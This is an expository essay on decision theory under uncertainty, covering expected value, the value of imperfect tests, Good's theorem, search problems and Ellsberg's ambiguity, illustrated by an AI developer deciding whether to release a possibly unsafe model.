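# When uncertainty reduces to expected value: costly information and the decision to release AI systems of doubtful safety

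## The result: why only the average matters when nothing more can be learned

Decision theory is the study of how to choose between actions whose results are uncertain. The standard method is to list each action's possible results, give each result a probability and a value, and choose the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face such a choice when they are unsure whether a new model is safe to release. Testing reduces the doubt without removing it, and it costs money and delays the release. A developer therefore has to decide when to act on what it already knows and when to test more first.

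Suppose the developer can learn nothing more before acting and cannot revise the act afterwards. A simple theorem, which takes a few lines to prove, shows that the developer can then replace an uncertain outcome with its expected value, the average of the possible outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. How widely those values scatter around the average makes no difference to the choice. Most mistakes come from applying the theorem where one of its conditions fails, or from confusing it with a stronger claim that sounds almost the same.

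### A release decision

A company has finished a model and can either release it or withhold it. The result of a release depends on the state of the world, which here means whether the model is safe or unsafe. The company assigns a probability of 0.9 to the model being safe. It also assigns each combination of option and state a utility, a number for how good the company would consider the result.

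| | Safe (probability 0.9) | Unsafe (probability 0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +10 | −50 | 4 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of releasing is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 9 − 5 = 4. Withholding is worth 0, so the company releases. The actual outcome will be either +10 or −50, but the decision depends only on the average, so a sure 4 or any other gamble averaging 4 would rank the same. If the probability of safety falls below 5/6, about 83%, the company withholds instead.

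Suppes, in *The Measurement of Belief*, gives an example with three options. A bread distributor must order 700, 800 or 900 loaves before knowing the weather. If it rains, the orders earn $21, $19 and $17 respectively; if it stays dry, they earn $21, $24 and $26.50. Anyone sure of rain orders 700 and anyone sure of dry weather orders 900, so 800 is never the best order for someone who knows the weather. But if the chance of rain is 58% and the distributor values every dollar alike, the orders earn $21.00, $21.10 and $20.99 on average, so 800 is best. Planning only for the likelier weather would have led the distributor to order 700, which shows that averaging over the states can give a different answer from betting on the most probable one.

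### The proof

Write U(a, s) for the utility of option a in state s, and P(s) for the probability of that state. The expected value of the option is

E[U(a)] = Σ P(s) × U(a, s),

where the sum runs over all the states. Now suppose that the utility has two parts, such as the revenue from a release and the harm it might do. Call them X(s) and Y(s). Then

Σ P(s) × (X(s) + Y(s)) = Σ P(s) × X(s) + Σ P(s) × Y(s),

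so the average of a total is the total of the averages. Mathematicians call this the linearity of expectation, and it holds whether or not the parts move together. Put the constant E[X] in place of the uncertain X and the right-hand side stays the same. The option's expected value therefore stays the same too. Do this for every option, and for as many parts as there are, and the ranking of the options is what it was before. Someone who ranks options by expected value, and who has only to pick one and live with it, makes the same choice from the averages as from the full spread of outcomes.

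Armstrong (2020) makes this point in *Probabilities, weights, sums* about an artificial agent that is unsure which of two reward functions is right. If the agent expects to learn nothing more about which is right, probabilities of one half each work exactly like fixed weights of one half each.

The result assumes that nothing more can be learned because picking the best option is not a linear operation. A company that must choose now gets the largest of the averages, max E[U(a)]. A company that learns the state first can pick a different option in each state, so it gets the average of the largest values, E[max U(a, s)], which is never smaller and often larger. In the release example, a company that learned its model was unsafe would withhold it, and the −50 would drop out of the sum. The value of a test depends on how often and how reliably it changes the company's choice in this way.

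### What the proof assumes

The argument needs four things to be true:

1. The set of options is fixed. If the company could also release the model to a hundred users, or spend a month on repairs, then comparing 4 with 0 leaves something out.
2. No evidence arrives before the choice.
3. The chooser cannot revise the choice afterwards. If the company can recall the model when harm appears, the −50 is the wrong entry, and the right one is whatever damage happens before the recall.
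4. The chooser maximises expected utility, which takes a probability for every state and a utility for every outcome.

Each of the later cases, from the release decision with a test for sale to OpenAI's decisions of 2026, tests one of these.

The last item on the list needs more defence than the others because it concerns how a person ought to choose, while the others only describe the situation. Zappia, in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, traces the rule's standing in economics to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1947, and its extension to subjective probabilities to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954. According to Suppes, Savage laid down axioms about preferences among decisions. Anyone whose preferences obey these axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility, with some set of probabilities and some scale of utilities.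 Not everybody accepts the axioms, and some people, even after reflection, refuse to average over probabilities they do not know.

### Doubt about the probability itself

The 0.9 in the release example looks firm, but a real company would be unsure of its figure. For a single choice with nothing more to learn, a shaky 0.9 should count for just as much as a firm one, though it is natural to feel that it should count for less.

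Suppose a system fails on either 1% or 19% of its uses, and the two rates are equally likely. The chance that it fails on any one use is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.10. For that one use, it is just as bad a bet as a system whose failure rate engineers have measured at 10% over a million trials.

In *Uncertainty about Probability*, Howard (1988) uses the example of nuclear power plant failures. He treats the unknown rate as a "definitive number", the number we would use as the probability if we knew it. He argues that logical consistency requires using the mean of that number's distribution as the probability of a single occurrence, rather than the median, which some people suggest. The mean and median can differ greatly. If the 1% rate had a probability of 0.6 and the 19% rate a probability of 0.4, the median would be 1% and the mean 8.2%.

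The general proof also works by rearranging a sum. In *Higher Order Probabilities*, a paper from the 1980s, Kyburg (2013) writes PP(P_i) for the probability that P_i is the correct probability function. The expected utility of an option a is then the sum, over the candidate functions i and the states s, of PP(P_i) × P_i(s) × U(a, s). If we sum over i first, each utility is multiplied by Σ PP(P_i) × P_i(s), which is an ordinary probability for the state s. The second-order probabilities affect the decision only through this average. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, credits the same observation to Max Woodbury. Averaging over second-order probabilities gives a "composite" probability, which is a single number of the kind they were supposed to improve on.

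In 1966 the economist Jacob Marschak asked a group of statisticians and economists whether a probability of a probability means anything, and he published their answers as Marschak (1974), in *Personal Probabilities of Probabilities*. He worried that we learn people's probabilities from their bets, and a bet on a hypothesis can't be settled, since most theories are "urns sealed forever". The psychologist Ward Edwards replied that one could always tip out the urn and count. Who was right hardly matters for the decision. Kyburg considers a bet on the tenth roll of a die that someone may have loaded, and notes that the payoff depends on how that roll falls, not on the die's long-run frequencies. Likewise, a company that releases a model gains or loses by what the model does.

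A shaky 10% differs from a firm 10% in how far the number would move if one learned more, according to Pearl (2013), *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, another paper from the 1980s. Pearl's example is a coin from a crooked gambler's basement. It has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of being biased to land heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance of being biased to land heads 40% of the time. Someone forced to bet on the next toss should bet as though the coin were fair, just as with a coin from their own pocket. But a confession from the gambler would shift the odds on the basement coin, while no comparable information is available about the pocket coin.

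Pearl also borrows a medical case from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A patient arrives with a 10% chance of gastric cancer, based only on how common the disease is at that clinic, and the specialist may be unwilling to decide anything yet. After many questions the figure may still be 10%, but the specialist now orders an endoscopy because no further question would change it much. Pearl then imagines a patient who refuses to answer. The refusal does not make the 10% any better founded, but it removes the reason for waiting, so the specialist has to act on the 10%.

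### Ten uses instead of one

Treating the 10% as the system's actual failure rate in later steps would require a stronger claim, because an uncertain quantity cannot in general be replaced by its mean.

In an extreme example from Savage, a person is convinced that a penny either always lands heads or always lands tails, and thinks the two equally likely. For one toss, this person gives heads a one-half chance, just as they would if they believed the penny was fair. For two tosses, they give two heads a one-half chance, whereas the chance with a fair penny is one quarter.

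The failing system behaves the same way, but the effect is smaller. If its failure rate is x, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − x)^n. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) starts its analysis of failure-free tests with this formula. Over ten uses, the chance is 90.4% at the 1% rate and 12.2% at the 19% rate. The average of the two is 51.3%, whereas a flat 10% rate gives 0.9^10, or 34.9%.

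The gap is wide enough to reverse a decision. If the company were offered a deal worth +10 if all ten uses go well and −10 if any fails, it would decline using the flat 10% failure rate, which values the deal at about −3.0, but accept using the correct figure, which values it at about +0.3. The flat rate also understates the chance of three or more failures in ten, giving 7.0% instead of 14.6%. Clean records and strings of failures are both more likely than the flat rate suggests because all ten uses share one unknown failure rate.

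This is consistent with the theorem, because the 51.3% is itself an average over the two possible rates, and the company that accepts the offer is maximising expected value. The error is to average the failure rate instead of the utility that results from it. Averaging the rate still gives the right answer when utility is proportional to the number of failures. The expected number in ten uses is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.9 = 1, which is also what the flat rate gives. A company that pays the same compensation for every failure can therefore use the 10%, but a company that loses its licence at the first failure has to work out its expected utility under each rate and average those.

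The flat rate also leaves out the fact that each use is evidence about the next. After one failure, the probability that the rate is 19% is 0.95, and the chance of failure on the next use rises from 10% to about 18%. After one success, the chance of failure falls to about 9%. Howard draws the same conclusion for reactors, where the failure of one plant in a group can significantly raise the probability of a second failure, even if that probability was initially low. Savage shows that past results are irrelevant to future ones only for a person who was certain of the rate at the outset.

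How much one needs to know about the distribution of the rate depends, then, on how many uses are at stake. The mean is enough for a single use, but Howard shows that for n uses the probability of any given number of failures depends on the first n moments, the averages of x, x² and so on up to x^n. The statistician Herman Chernoff, in his reply to Marschak, raised a problem this creates for testing. If many coins each have their own bias and each is tossed once, the share of heads is an estimate of the average bias. But it doesn't help estimate the average of the squared bias, so it cannot settle a decision that depends on two tosses of the same coin.

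*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a common way for safety engineers to estimate a component's failure probability from a small sample. They start by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, update on the trials, and take the mean of the resulting distribution. With f failures in n trials, the mean is (f + 1)/(n + 2). After ten trials without a failure, it is 1/12, or about 8.3%, which is the right probability of failure for the eleventh use. But the chance that the next ten uses all go well is 52% on the full distribution, and only 42% if one treats 8.3% as the known failure rate.

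### When plugging in the mean is safe

Economists and control engineers call the stronger claim certainty equivalence. Where it holds, one can replace an uncertain quantity with its mean, solve the problem as if there were no uncertainty, and still reach the right decision. This is useful because modeling every consequence in every state is too much work for most applied purposes. Freixas (1990), in *Certainty Equivalent*, defines the "certainty equivalent problem" as finding the conditions under which this simplification is sound.

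The plainest condition is that the payoff of every option is linear in the quantity, as with a fixed cost per failure. A less obvious one goes back to Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957, and concerns quadratic losses. Suppose someone has to choose a number a as close as possible to an uncertain number W, whose mean is m, and the loss is the square of the distance between them. Then

E[(a − W)²] = (a − m)² + E[(W − m)²].

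The cross term disappears because W − m averages to zero. The last term is the loss from uncertainty, which does not depend on a. So the best a is the one nearest to m, exactly as if W were known to equal m.

Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, extends this to plans over several periods. Under certain conditions, the first action of the best strategy is the one a planner would take if every uncertain element were equal to its mean. Hansen and Sargent, in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, name the conditions as quadratic objectives and linear laws of motion, and describe the method in two steps. The planner first optimises as if the future were known, then replaces the unknown values with their best forecasts. QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* checks the result by varying the size of the random shocks in a small simulated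 system. The rule for controlling the system stays the same whatever the size of the shocks, but the expected loss grows with their variance.

The conditions listed above are enough for the reduction to expected value, but Theil's result shows that the same first move can be right without all of them. His planner learns and revises the plan in every period, yet the prospect of learning doesn't change the first move. The shocks are added to the system without changing how it responds to control, and the planner can always correct by as much as the new information requires. A release decision has little in common with Theil's problem. It is closer to all-or-nothing, it may be impossible to reverse, and there is no particular reason why the harm from an unsafe model should grow quadratically.

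The result holds approximately when payoffs are smooth and the uncertainty is small. If the uncertain quantity has a standard deviation of σ, using its mean shifts the best action by an amount of order σ², so halving σ cuts the error to about a quarter. The title of Edmond Malinvaud's 1969 article, *First Order Certainty Equivalence*, which Freixas lists alongside Simon's and Theil's work, refers to this order of approximation. The approximation does not help when the doubt is between a harmless model and a catastrophic one.

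The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) show how acting only on the mean can increase the expected loss. In their example, the loss is the plain distance from W, the only options are −1 and +1, and W is −1 with a probability of 99% and 99 with a probability of 1%. The mean of W is 0, so a planner who looks only at the mean finds the two options equally good and may well choose +1. If that option were slightly closer to zero, the planner would definitely choose it. The expected loss is 2.96 for +1 but only 1 for −1. The notes also prove that, when the loss is a distance of this kind, acting on the mean never leads to more than three times the minimum expected loss, though there is no such guarantee for other losses.

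### Caution is already in the utilities

The theorem is about average utility, and a person's aversion to risk is already reflected in the utilities they assign. If the table held sums of money or numbers of lives instead, deciding on the average might be reckless, since enough small gains could outweigh any disaster. Marschak recalls that Daniel Bernoulli had already rejected the assumption that utility rises linearly with money in the eighteenth century.

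Suppose a company with $60 million is considering a release that has a 0.9 probability of gaining it $10 million and a 0.1 probability of losing it $50 million. On average, the release gains $4 million. But if the company's utility is the logarithm of its wealth, so that each further dollar matters less than the one before, the release is worth as much to it as having about $57.6 million for certain. That is less than the $60 million it already has, so it withholds the model.

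Likewise, a government that thinks one accident with a thousand deaths is worse than a thousand accidents with one death each should assign the large accident more than a thousand times the loss of a small one. It should then take the average, since a further penalty for risk would count the same concern twice. In the release example, the −50 is meant to include all the weight the company thinks a disaster deserves. If the company thinks −100 is more accurate, releasing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so it should not release the model.

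## A release decision with a test for sale

The company in the release example had to decide using only what it already knew. It gave its model a 0.9 chance of being safe, and releasing had an expected utility of 4, so it released the model. Suppose someone now offers to test the model and report the result before the company decides. The options and their utilities stay the same.

A perfect test would reveal for certain whether the model is safe. The company would release a safe model for +10 and withhold an unsafe one for 0, so before seeing the result it expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Without the test it expects 4, so the value of perfect information is 9 − 4 = 5. This equals the expected loss the test prevents, since releasing an unsafe model has a probability of 0.1 and would lose the company 50. No test can be worth more than 5, so the company can turn down any test that costs more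 than that, including the cost of delay, however accurate it is.

### What an imperfect test is worth

Suppose the test on offer has a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. It flags 80% of unsafe models, but also 10% of safe ones. (These figures are invented; the later case of a model with a planted goal has measured ones.) Multiplying the company's probabilities by these rates gives the chance of each combination:

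| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Clear | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.83 |

By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability that the model is unsafe is the entry in the unsafe column divided by the total for that row:

P(unsafe | flagged) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.471

P(unsafe | clear) = 0.02 / 0.83 ≈ 0.024

A flagged model is still slightly more likely to be safe than unsafe, because the company initially thought it very likely to be safe. But releasing it would be worth 0.529 × 10 − 0.471 × 50, or about −18.2, so the company withholds it and gets 0. Releasing a model with a clear result is worth 0.976 × 10 − 0.024 × 50, or about 8.55. Before the test, the company therefore expects 0.17 × 0 + 0.83 × 8.55 = 7.1. That is 3.1 more than it expects without the test, so it should buy the test at any price below 3.1.

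All of the 3.1 comes from withholding flagged models. A company that planned to release whatever the result would expect 0.17 × (−18.2) + 0.83 × 8.55 = −3.1 + 7.1 = 4, the same as before the test. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove that whenever the action is already fixed, the expected loss after seeing evidence, averaged over the possible evidence, equals the expected loss before. They point out that a planner who scores checks by how much they reduce the risk of a fixed action would never check anything.

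If the false-alarm rate stays at 0.1 and the detection rate is d, the chance that the model is safe and flagged is still 0.09, and the chance that it is unsafe and flagged is 0.1 × d. Releasing flagged models adds 0.09 × 10 − 0.1 × d × 50 = 0.9 − 5d to the company's expected value. This is positive when d is below 0.18, so the company then does better to release the model even if the test flags it, and the test is worth nothing. At a detection rate of 0.15, for instance, a flag raises the probability that the model is unsafe from 10% to about 14%, but the company would withhold the model only if that probability were above 1/6, or about 17%. The flag gives the company relevant information about the model but doesn't change its decision.

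The test is worth buying only if some possible result would change the company's decision and the gain from changing it, averaged over all the results, exceeds the cost of the test. Otherwise, the company can release based on its expected value of 4, as if no test were for sale.

Valuing tests one at a time can miss tests that are useful only together. Suppose two tests each have a detection rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, and their errors are independent. A flag from either one alone leaves the probability that the model is unsafe below 1/6, so neither is worth anything by itself. Flags from both raise it to about 24%, and the company would withhold the model. The pair is worth 0.1 × 0.25 × 50 − 0.9 × 0.09 × 10 = 0.44. Wang and colleagues found this problem in their software, which decides whether an AI agent should check a remembered fact before acting on it. When the software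 valued checks one at a time, it let only 17% of the safe actions go ahead. When it also looked for useful pairs, it let all of them go ahead, but the average cost of checking rose from 0.059 to 1.213.

### Testing pays in a middle band of stakes

It is natural to think that the more harm a model could do, the more a test is worth. In the release example that holds only up to a point. Let H be the harm from releasing an unsafe model, which was 50 before, and let the test cost 1. The company can follow any of these policies:

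| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release without testing | 9 − 0.1 × H |
| Test, and release if the result is clear | 7.1 − 0.02 × H |
| Withhold without testing | 0 |

If H is below 23.75, the company should release without testing, because the expected harm the test would prevent is less than the fee plus the benefit lost to false alarms. If H is between 23.75 and 355, it should test. If H is above 355, it should withhold without testing. The test misses one unsafe model in five, which leaves a 2.4% chance that a model with a clear result is unsafe. If H were 500, the company would withhold even after a clear result, so the test could not change its decision.

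Wang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any imperfect test that is equally reliable in both states, except that the middle band disappears if the test costs too much. Their example is an agent that remembers a shipping address from sixty days ago. It should use the address unchecked for routine documents, but check it before sending something valuable, and decline to send the valuable item if it can't confirm the address. The agent is equally sure of its memory in each case. In simulations, they kept the memories and actions fixed and changed only the size of the possible loss. Their software ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. At the high level it allowed no harmful actions, while a version that ignored the size of the loss allowed them in 64.2% of cases. But at the medium level both versions allowed them in 64.2% of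 cases, so considering the size of the loss helped only when the loss was large enough to change which checks the software made.

A perfect test is an exception to the upper limit. The company would expect 9 minus the test's cost however large H was, so any cost below 9 would be worth paying when the alternative is to withhold. If a test sometimes misses unsafe models, its detection rate must rise as the harm grows. If an unsafe release cost 10,000, a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 and a cost of 1 would be worth buying only if it detected more than 99.3% of unsafe models. This makes it hard to justify a release with catastrophic risks by testing, because a model that passed an ordinary test would still be too risky to release.

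The company's initial confidence has a similar effect. With H back at 50 and a free test, the company releases even after a flag if it starts out more than 97.6% sure that its model is safe, and withholds even after a clear result if it starts out less than 52.6% sure. The test is worth most, about 5.8, when the initial probability of safety is 5/6, where the company would be indifferent between releasing and withholding without the test.

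### Why free evidence never hurts

Leaving aside its price, the test never lowered the company's expected value in any version of the example. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this is true of any free evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone betting on a horse may know that the champion jockey will ride it, along with other relevant facts. If a probability is only a relation between a claim and a body of evidence, then the probability based on the jockey alone is correct relative to that evidence, and it is hard to say why the bettor should prefer the one based on everything they know. Good answered that a person who maximises expected utility expects to choose at least as well by using more evidence.

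For the proof, let e be a possible result of the test and P(e | s) its probability in state s. Define

g(a, e) = Σ P(s) × P(e | s) × U(a, s),

summing over the states. This is the part of option a's expected value that comes from the cases in which the result is e. For the release example it takes these values:

| | Flagged | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | −3.1 | 7.1 | 4 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

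A company that chooses now must pick one row, so it gets the largest row total, max Σ g(a, e), where the maximum is over options a and the sum is over results e. A company that sees the result first can pick the best entry in each column, so it gets Σ max g(a, e). By Bayes' rule, g(a, e) is option a's expected utility after result e, multiplied by the probability of that result. That probability is the same for every option, so the best entry in a column is also the best choice after that result.

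Call the best choice without the test a*. In each column the best entry is at least as large as the entry for a*, since a* is one of the options. Adding up the columns gives

Σ max g(a, e) ≥ Σ g(a*, e) = max Σ g(a, e),

which is the theorem. The two sides are equal only if a* remains a best choice after every result that could occur. In the example the left side is 0 + 7.1 and the right side is 4.

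The idea is older than Good's note. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports finding it in two manuscript pages that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Savage proved a version in 1954. Torsell adds the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931. Ramsey drew a graph of the value of the best choice against the probability of the uncertain proposition. For the release decision, the graph is flat at 0 until the probability of safety reaches 5/6, then rises in a straight line to 10. The test moves the company's probability of safety from 0.9 to either 0.529 or 0.976, and the average of these, weighted by how likely each result is, is still 0.9. Because the two points lie on opposite sides of the bend, the graph's average height at them, weighted the same way, is 7.1, compared with 4 at 0.9. A weak test that moves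 the probability only along the rising line leaves the average height at 4, so it is worthless.

One of the proof's assumptions that Skyrms lists is that looking at a thing does not change it. He recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check. A company that tests its model by connecting it to live systems may also violate this assumption, if an unsafe model would do its damage during the test.

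The theorem also assumes that people know they will update correctly on the evidence and then choose the best option. If this assumption fails, free evidence can do harm. Suppose the company has a policy of withholding any flagged model, whatever the quality of the test. With the weak test, which detects only 15% of unsafe models, the company's expected value falls from 4 to 3.85. It would do better to refuse the test, even if it were free, and better still to change the policy.

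Finally, the proof depends on how one defines expected utility. Evidential decision theorists hold that people should treat their own choices as evidence about the world. Skyrms uses a variation on Newcomb's problem to show that Good's theorem fails for them. Someone can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a clear box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected them to take that box alone. Evidential decision theorists take just the opaque box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. If the experimenter first offers them a free look inside, they refuse. They know that after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's general conclusion "clearly false" and attributes the failure to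 the proof's presuppositions. The theorem is safer to use for the release decision, since nobody has made the model safe or unsafe by predicting what the company will do.

### When one test is better than another

A company may have several tests to choose from. Test A is at least as valuable as test B for every decision maker, whatever their options, utilities and initial probabilities, if and only if one could imitate B by scrambling A's results at random, without knowing the true state. The statistician David Blackwell proved this in the early 1950s.

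Suppose a clerk loses half the flags from the test with a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and reports the models they flagged as clear. The clerk's reports amount to a test with rates of 0.4 and 0.05, which is worth 1.55 to the company instead of 3.1. Nobody could prefer the clerk's reports to the originals, since anyone who had the originals could throw away half the flags themselves.

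Blackwell's ranking leaves most pairs of tests unranked. Suppose a more cautious test detects only half of unsafe models but flags just 1% of safe ones. Neither this test nor the original is a scrambled version of the other, so the better choice depends on the decision. With a harm of 50, the original test is worth 3.1 and the cautious one 2.41. With a harm of 10, the original is worth nothing, because the company would release despite a flag, while the cautious test is worth 0.41. The order changes at a harm of 27. The cautious test gives the right answer 94.1% of the time and the original only 89%, yet at a harm of 50 the company should prefer the original. A developer therefore can't decide whether to buy a safety test from its published accuracy alone.

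### Choosing what to examine first

So far the company has had only one model to examine. It may instead have several candidates, of which it will use only one, and each may cost something to investigate. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem, which he named after Pandora. Pandora faces several closed boxes, each with its own known distribution of rewards and cost of opening. She opens them one at a time, can stop whenever she likes, and keeps the best reward she has found.

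Weitzman's (1979) *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* begins with an organisation that wants a cheaper way to make a product. The alpha technology would save 100 or 55, with equal probability. Researching it costs 15 and takes one period. The omega technology would save 240 with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Researching it costs 20 and takes two periods. Interest is 10% per period. The organisation should research omega first, although alpha looks better on every usual measure. Alpha is cheaper and quicker to research, and its savings have a higher mean, a higher minimum and a lower variance. If the organisation could research only one technology, alpha would be worth 55.5 and omega 19.7. When it can research both, starting with omega has an expected value of 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. This is because the organisation has no need to research alpha if omega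 succeeds, whereas omega is still worth researching if alpha saves only 55.

Weitzman's general rule gives each box a reservation price, the sure reward that would make Pandora indifferent between opening the box and leaving it shut. If opening takes no time, the reservation price z of a box with cost c and reward x satisfies

c = E[max(x − z, 0)].

She should always open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once she has found a reward above the reservation price of every unopened box. With the delays included, omega's reservation price is about 58 and alpha's about 56. Only rewards above the reservation price affect it, so making a box's bad outcomes worse doesn't change when to open it. Weitzman warns that the rule depends heavily on its assumptions. It fails if, for example, opening one box reveals information about another.

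It also requires Pandora to open a box before she can take it, so she can never do what the company did at the start, which was to release an untested model based on its average value. Doval (2017) removes this requirement in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*. In her example, a student can visit a school before enrolling but doesn't have to. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 to the student, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so its average value is 2.5. Visiting costs 0.25. Suppose not going to school is worth 1.5. The visit would change the student's mind only if the school turned out to be worth 1, and the expected gain from that is 0.25 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.125. This is less than the cost of the visit, so the student should enrol without visiting.

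Doval shows that when there is a single box, the choice depends on how good the fallback is. If the fallback is poor, the agent takes the box unopened. If it is very good, the agent keeps the fallback. If it is in between, the agent pays to look inside the box before choosing. For school A, the cutoffs are fallback values of 2 and 4.

The release decision fits this scheme if the model is a box that holds +10 or −50, withholding it is a fallback worth 0, and opening the box means buying a perfect test. As before, the company should buy the test if it costs less than 5. If the fallback is worth 3 instead, perhaps because the company can keep selling an older model, then finding out that the new model is unsafe saves 53, and the company should pay up to 5.3. The test is worth at most 5.4, when the fallback is worth 4, the same as the untested model. If the test costs more than that, Doval's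 analysis implies that the company can treat the model as a known reward of 4 for the rest of its search, whatever its other options are. The reduction to expected value can therefore hold even when the company could learn more, if learning costs too much.

For a box with a lower opening cost, the answer can depend on what the agent finds in other boxes. Suppose the student also has a place at school B, which is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability and also costs 0.25 to visit, and that staying out of school is now worth 0. Under Weitzman's rule the student would visit A first, but visiting B first is better. If B is worth 0, the student enrols at A without a visit, because A is better than B even at its worst. If B is worth 3, the student visits A as well, in case it is worth 5. This plan is worth 2.625, compared with about 2.56 for starting with A. So the student can decide on A's average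 value when B is worth 0, but not when B is worth 3. Doval finds that no simple ranking of the boxes gives the best order in general, although she identifies conditions under which Weitzman's order is still right.

### Treatments that are probably better

Health services make a decision much like the company's when they choose whether to pay for a new treatment. Clinical researchers usually ask whether a trial has found a statistically significant benefit, meaning one too large to be likely if the treatment were no better than the old one. Claxton (1999) argued in *The irrelevance of inference* that a health service should instead adopt the treatment with the higher average net benefit, whether or not the difference is significant, and decide separately whether more research is worth paying for.

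*A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* sets out net monetary benefit as the quantity that should decide whether to adopt a treatment. For a treatment with health effect E and cost C, it equals E × λ − C, where λ is the amount the health service will pay for each unit of health. Suppose a new treatment gives patients an average of 0.1 more years of healthy life than the old one and costs £1,000 more, and the health service values a healthy year at £20,000. The new treatment's advantage is 0.1 × 20,000 − 1,000 = £1,000 per patient. If the trial was small and this estimate has a standard error of £800, the p-value is about 0.21, well above the usual limit of 0.05. A health service that insisted on significance would keep the old treatment and forgo an expected £1,000 of net benefit per patient.

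The uncertainty still matters when deciding whether to pay for more research. If the health service's beliefs about the advantage follow a bell curve with this average and standard error, there is a 10.6% chance that the new treatment is worse. When it is worse, the average loss is about £383 per patient. The value of perfect information is therefore about 0.106 × £383, or £40 per patient. If 100,000 people will need the treatment, a perfect trial would be worth about £4 million, and a good real trial could easily be worth £1 million. If only 10,000 people will need it, even a perfect trial would be worth just £400,000, so the health service shouldn't pay £1 million for one. The p-value and the decision to adopt are the same in both cases.

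*Smaller clinical trials for decision making* reanalyses a real trial of a treatment that saved money and improved health, as if the trial had recruited fewer people. As the sample shrank, the health benefit became less likely to be statistically significant, but the conclusion that the treatment was worth adopting hardly changed. *Decision curve analysis* argues that statistical models that predict patients' illnesses shouldn't need to show a significant net benefit before use, because that could require samples in the millions and would keep useful models from patients in the meantime. It compares using such a model to a statistician taking the bus that seems faster on the available data, then collecting more bus times for the next trip.

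An AI developer could misuse statistical significance to justify either releasing or withholding a model. If a small set of tests finds no significant evidence of harm, that is a weak reason to release, because the tests may have had little chance of finding any. A lack of significant evidence that the model is safe also doesn't show that the developer should withhold it. The developer needs the posterior probabilities and the utilities to make either decision.

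Claxton's advice to decide on adoption first and research second works poorly if adoption ends research. Patients who can get a new treatment from any doctor have little reason to join a trial that might give them the old one. The health service must then choose between adopting the treatment now, with no further evidence, and withholding it while the trial runs. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* calls the second policy "only in research", as opposed to "approval with research", where patients get the treatment while researchers collect more data.

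Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 patients in the example would go without the new treatment during the trial. The wait would cost £1 million in expected benefit, and the trial itself another £1 million. Perfect information about the treatment would be worth about £4 million for the other 99,000 patients, so a sufficiently informative trial would justify the wait. If 5,000 patients had to go without, the wait alone would cost £5 million, which is more than any trial could be worth, and the health service should adopt the treatment at once. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* applies this kind of calculation repeatedly while a trial is running. It counts the benefit to patients treated during the next stage and to those treated afterwards, and the trial continues only if the total exceeds the value of deciding now by more than the cost of the extra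 data.

The health service may also be able to reverse an adoption, but at a cost. Some treatments have a high initial cost that later health gains offset over time. If the health service adopts one and then finds it doesn't work, it can stop treating new patients but can't recover what it has already spent. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* notes that large unrecoverable costs can favour waiting even when the decision is formally reversible. The extra value of waiting is even greater when a choice can't be undone at all, as with the road through a Paris forest discussed later.

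## Ellsberg's urns: when the probabilities are unknown

Every calculation so far starts from a probability, such as the 0.9 chance that the company's model is safe. A critic might object that nobody knows this number for a new AI system, because there is no long record of failures in similar systems and experts who examine the same model disagree. If so, the company could not calculate an expected value.

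The critic doubts that the company can arrive at 10% in the first place, so it isn't enough to answer that a shaky 10% counts for as much as a firm 10% in a single choice. Economists call uncertainty "ambiguity" when the probabilities are unknown. The best-known argument for treating ambiguity differently from uncertainty with known probabilities comes from Daniel Ellsberg. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) described choices in which many reasonable people do not follow Savage's axioms and do not want to.

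### An urn with ninety balls

An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and there are four possible bets on its colour:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

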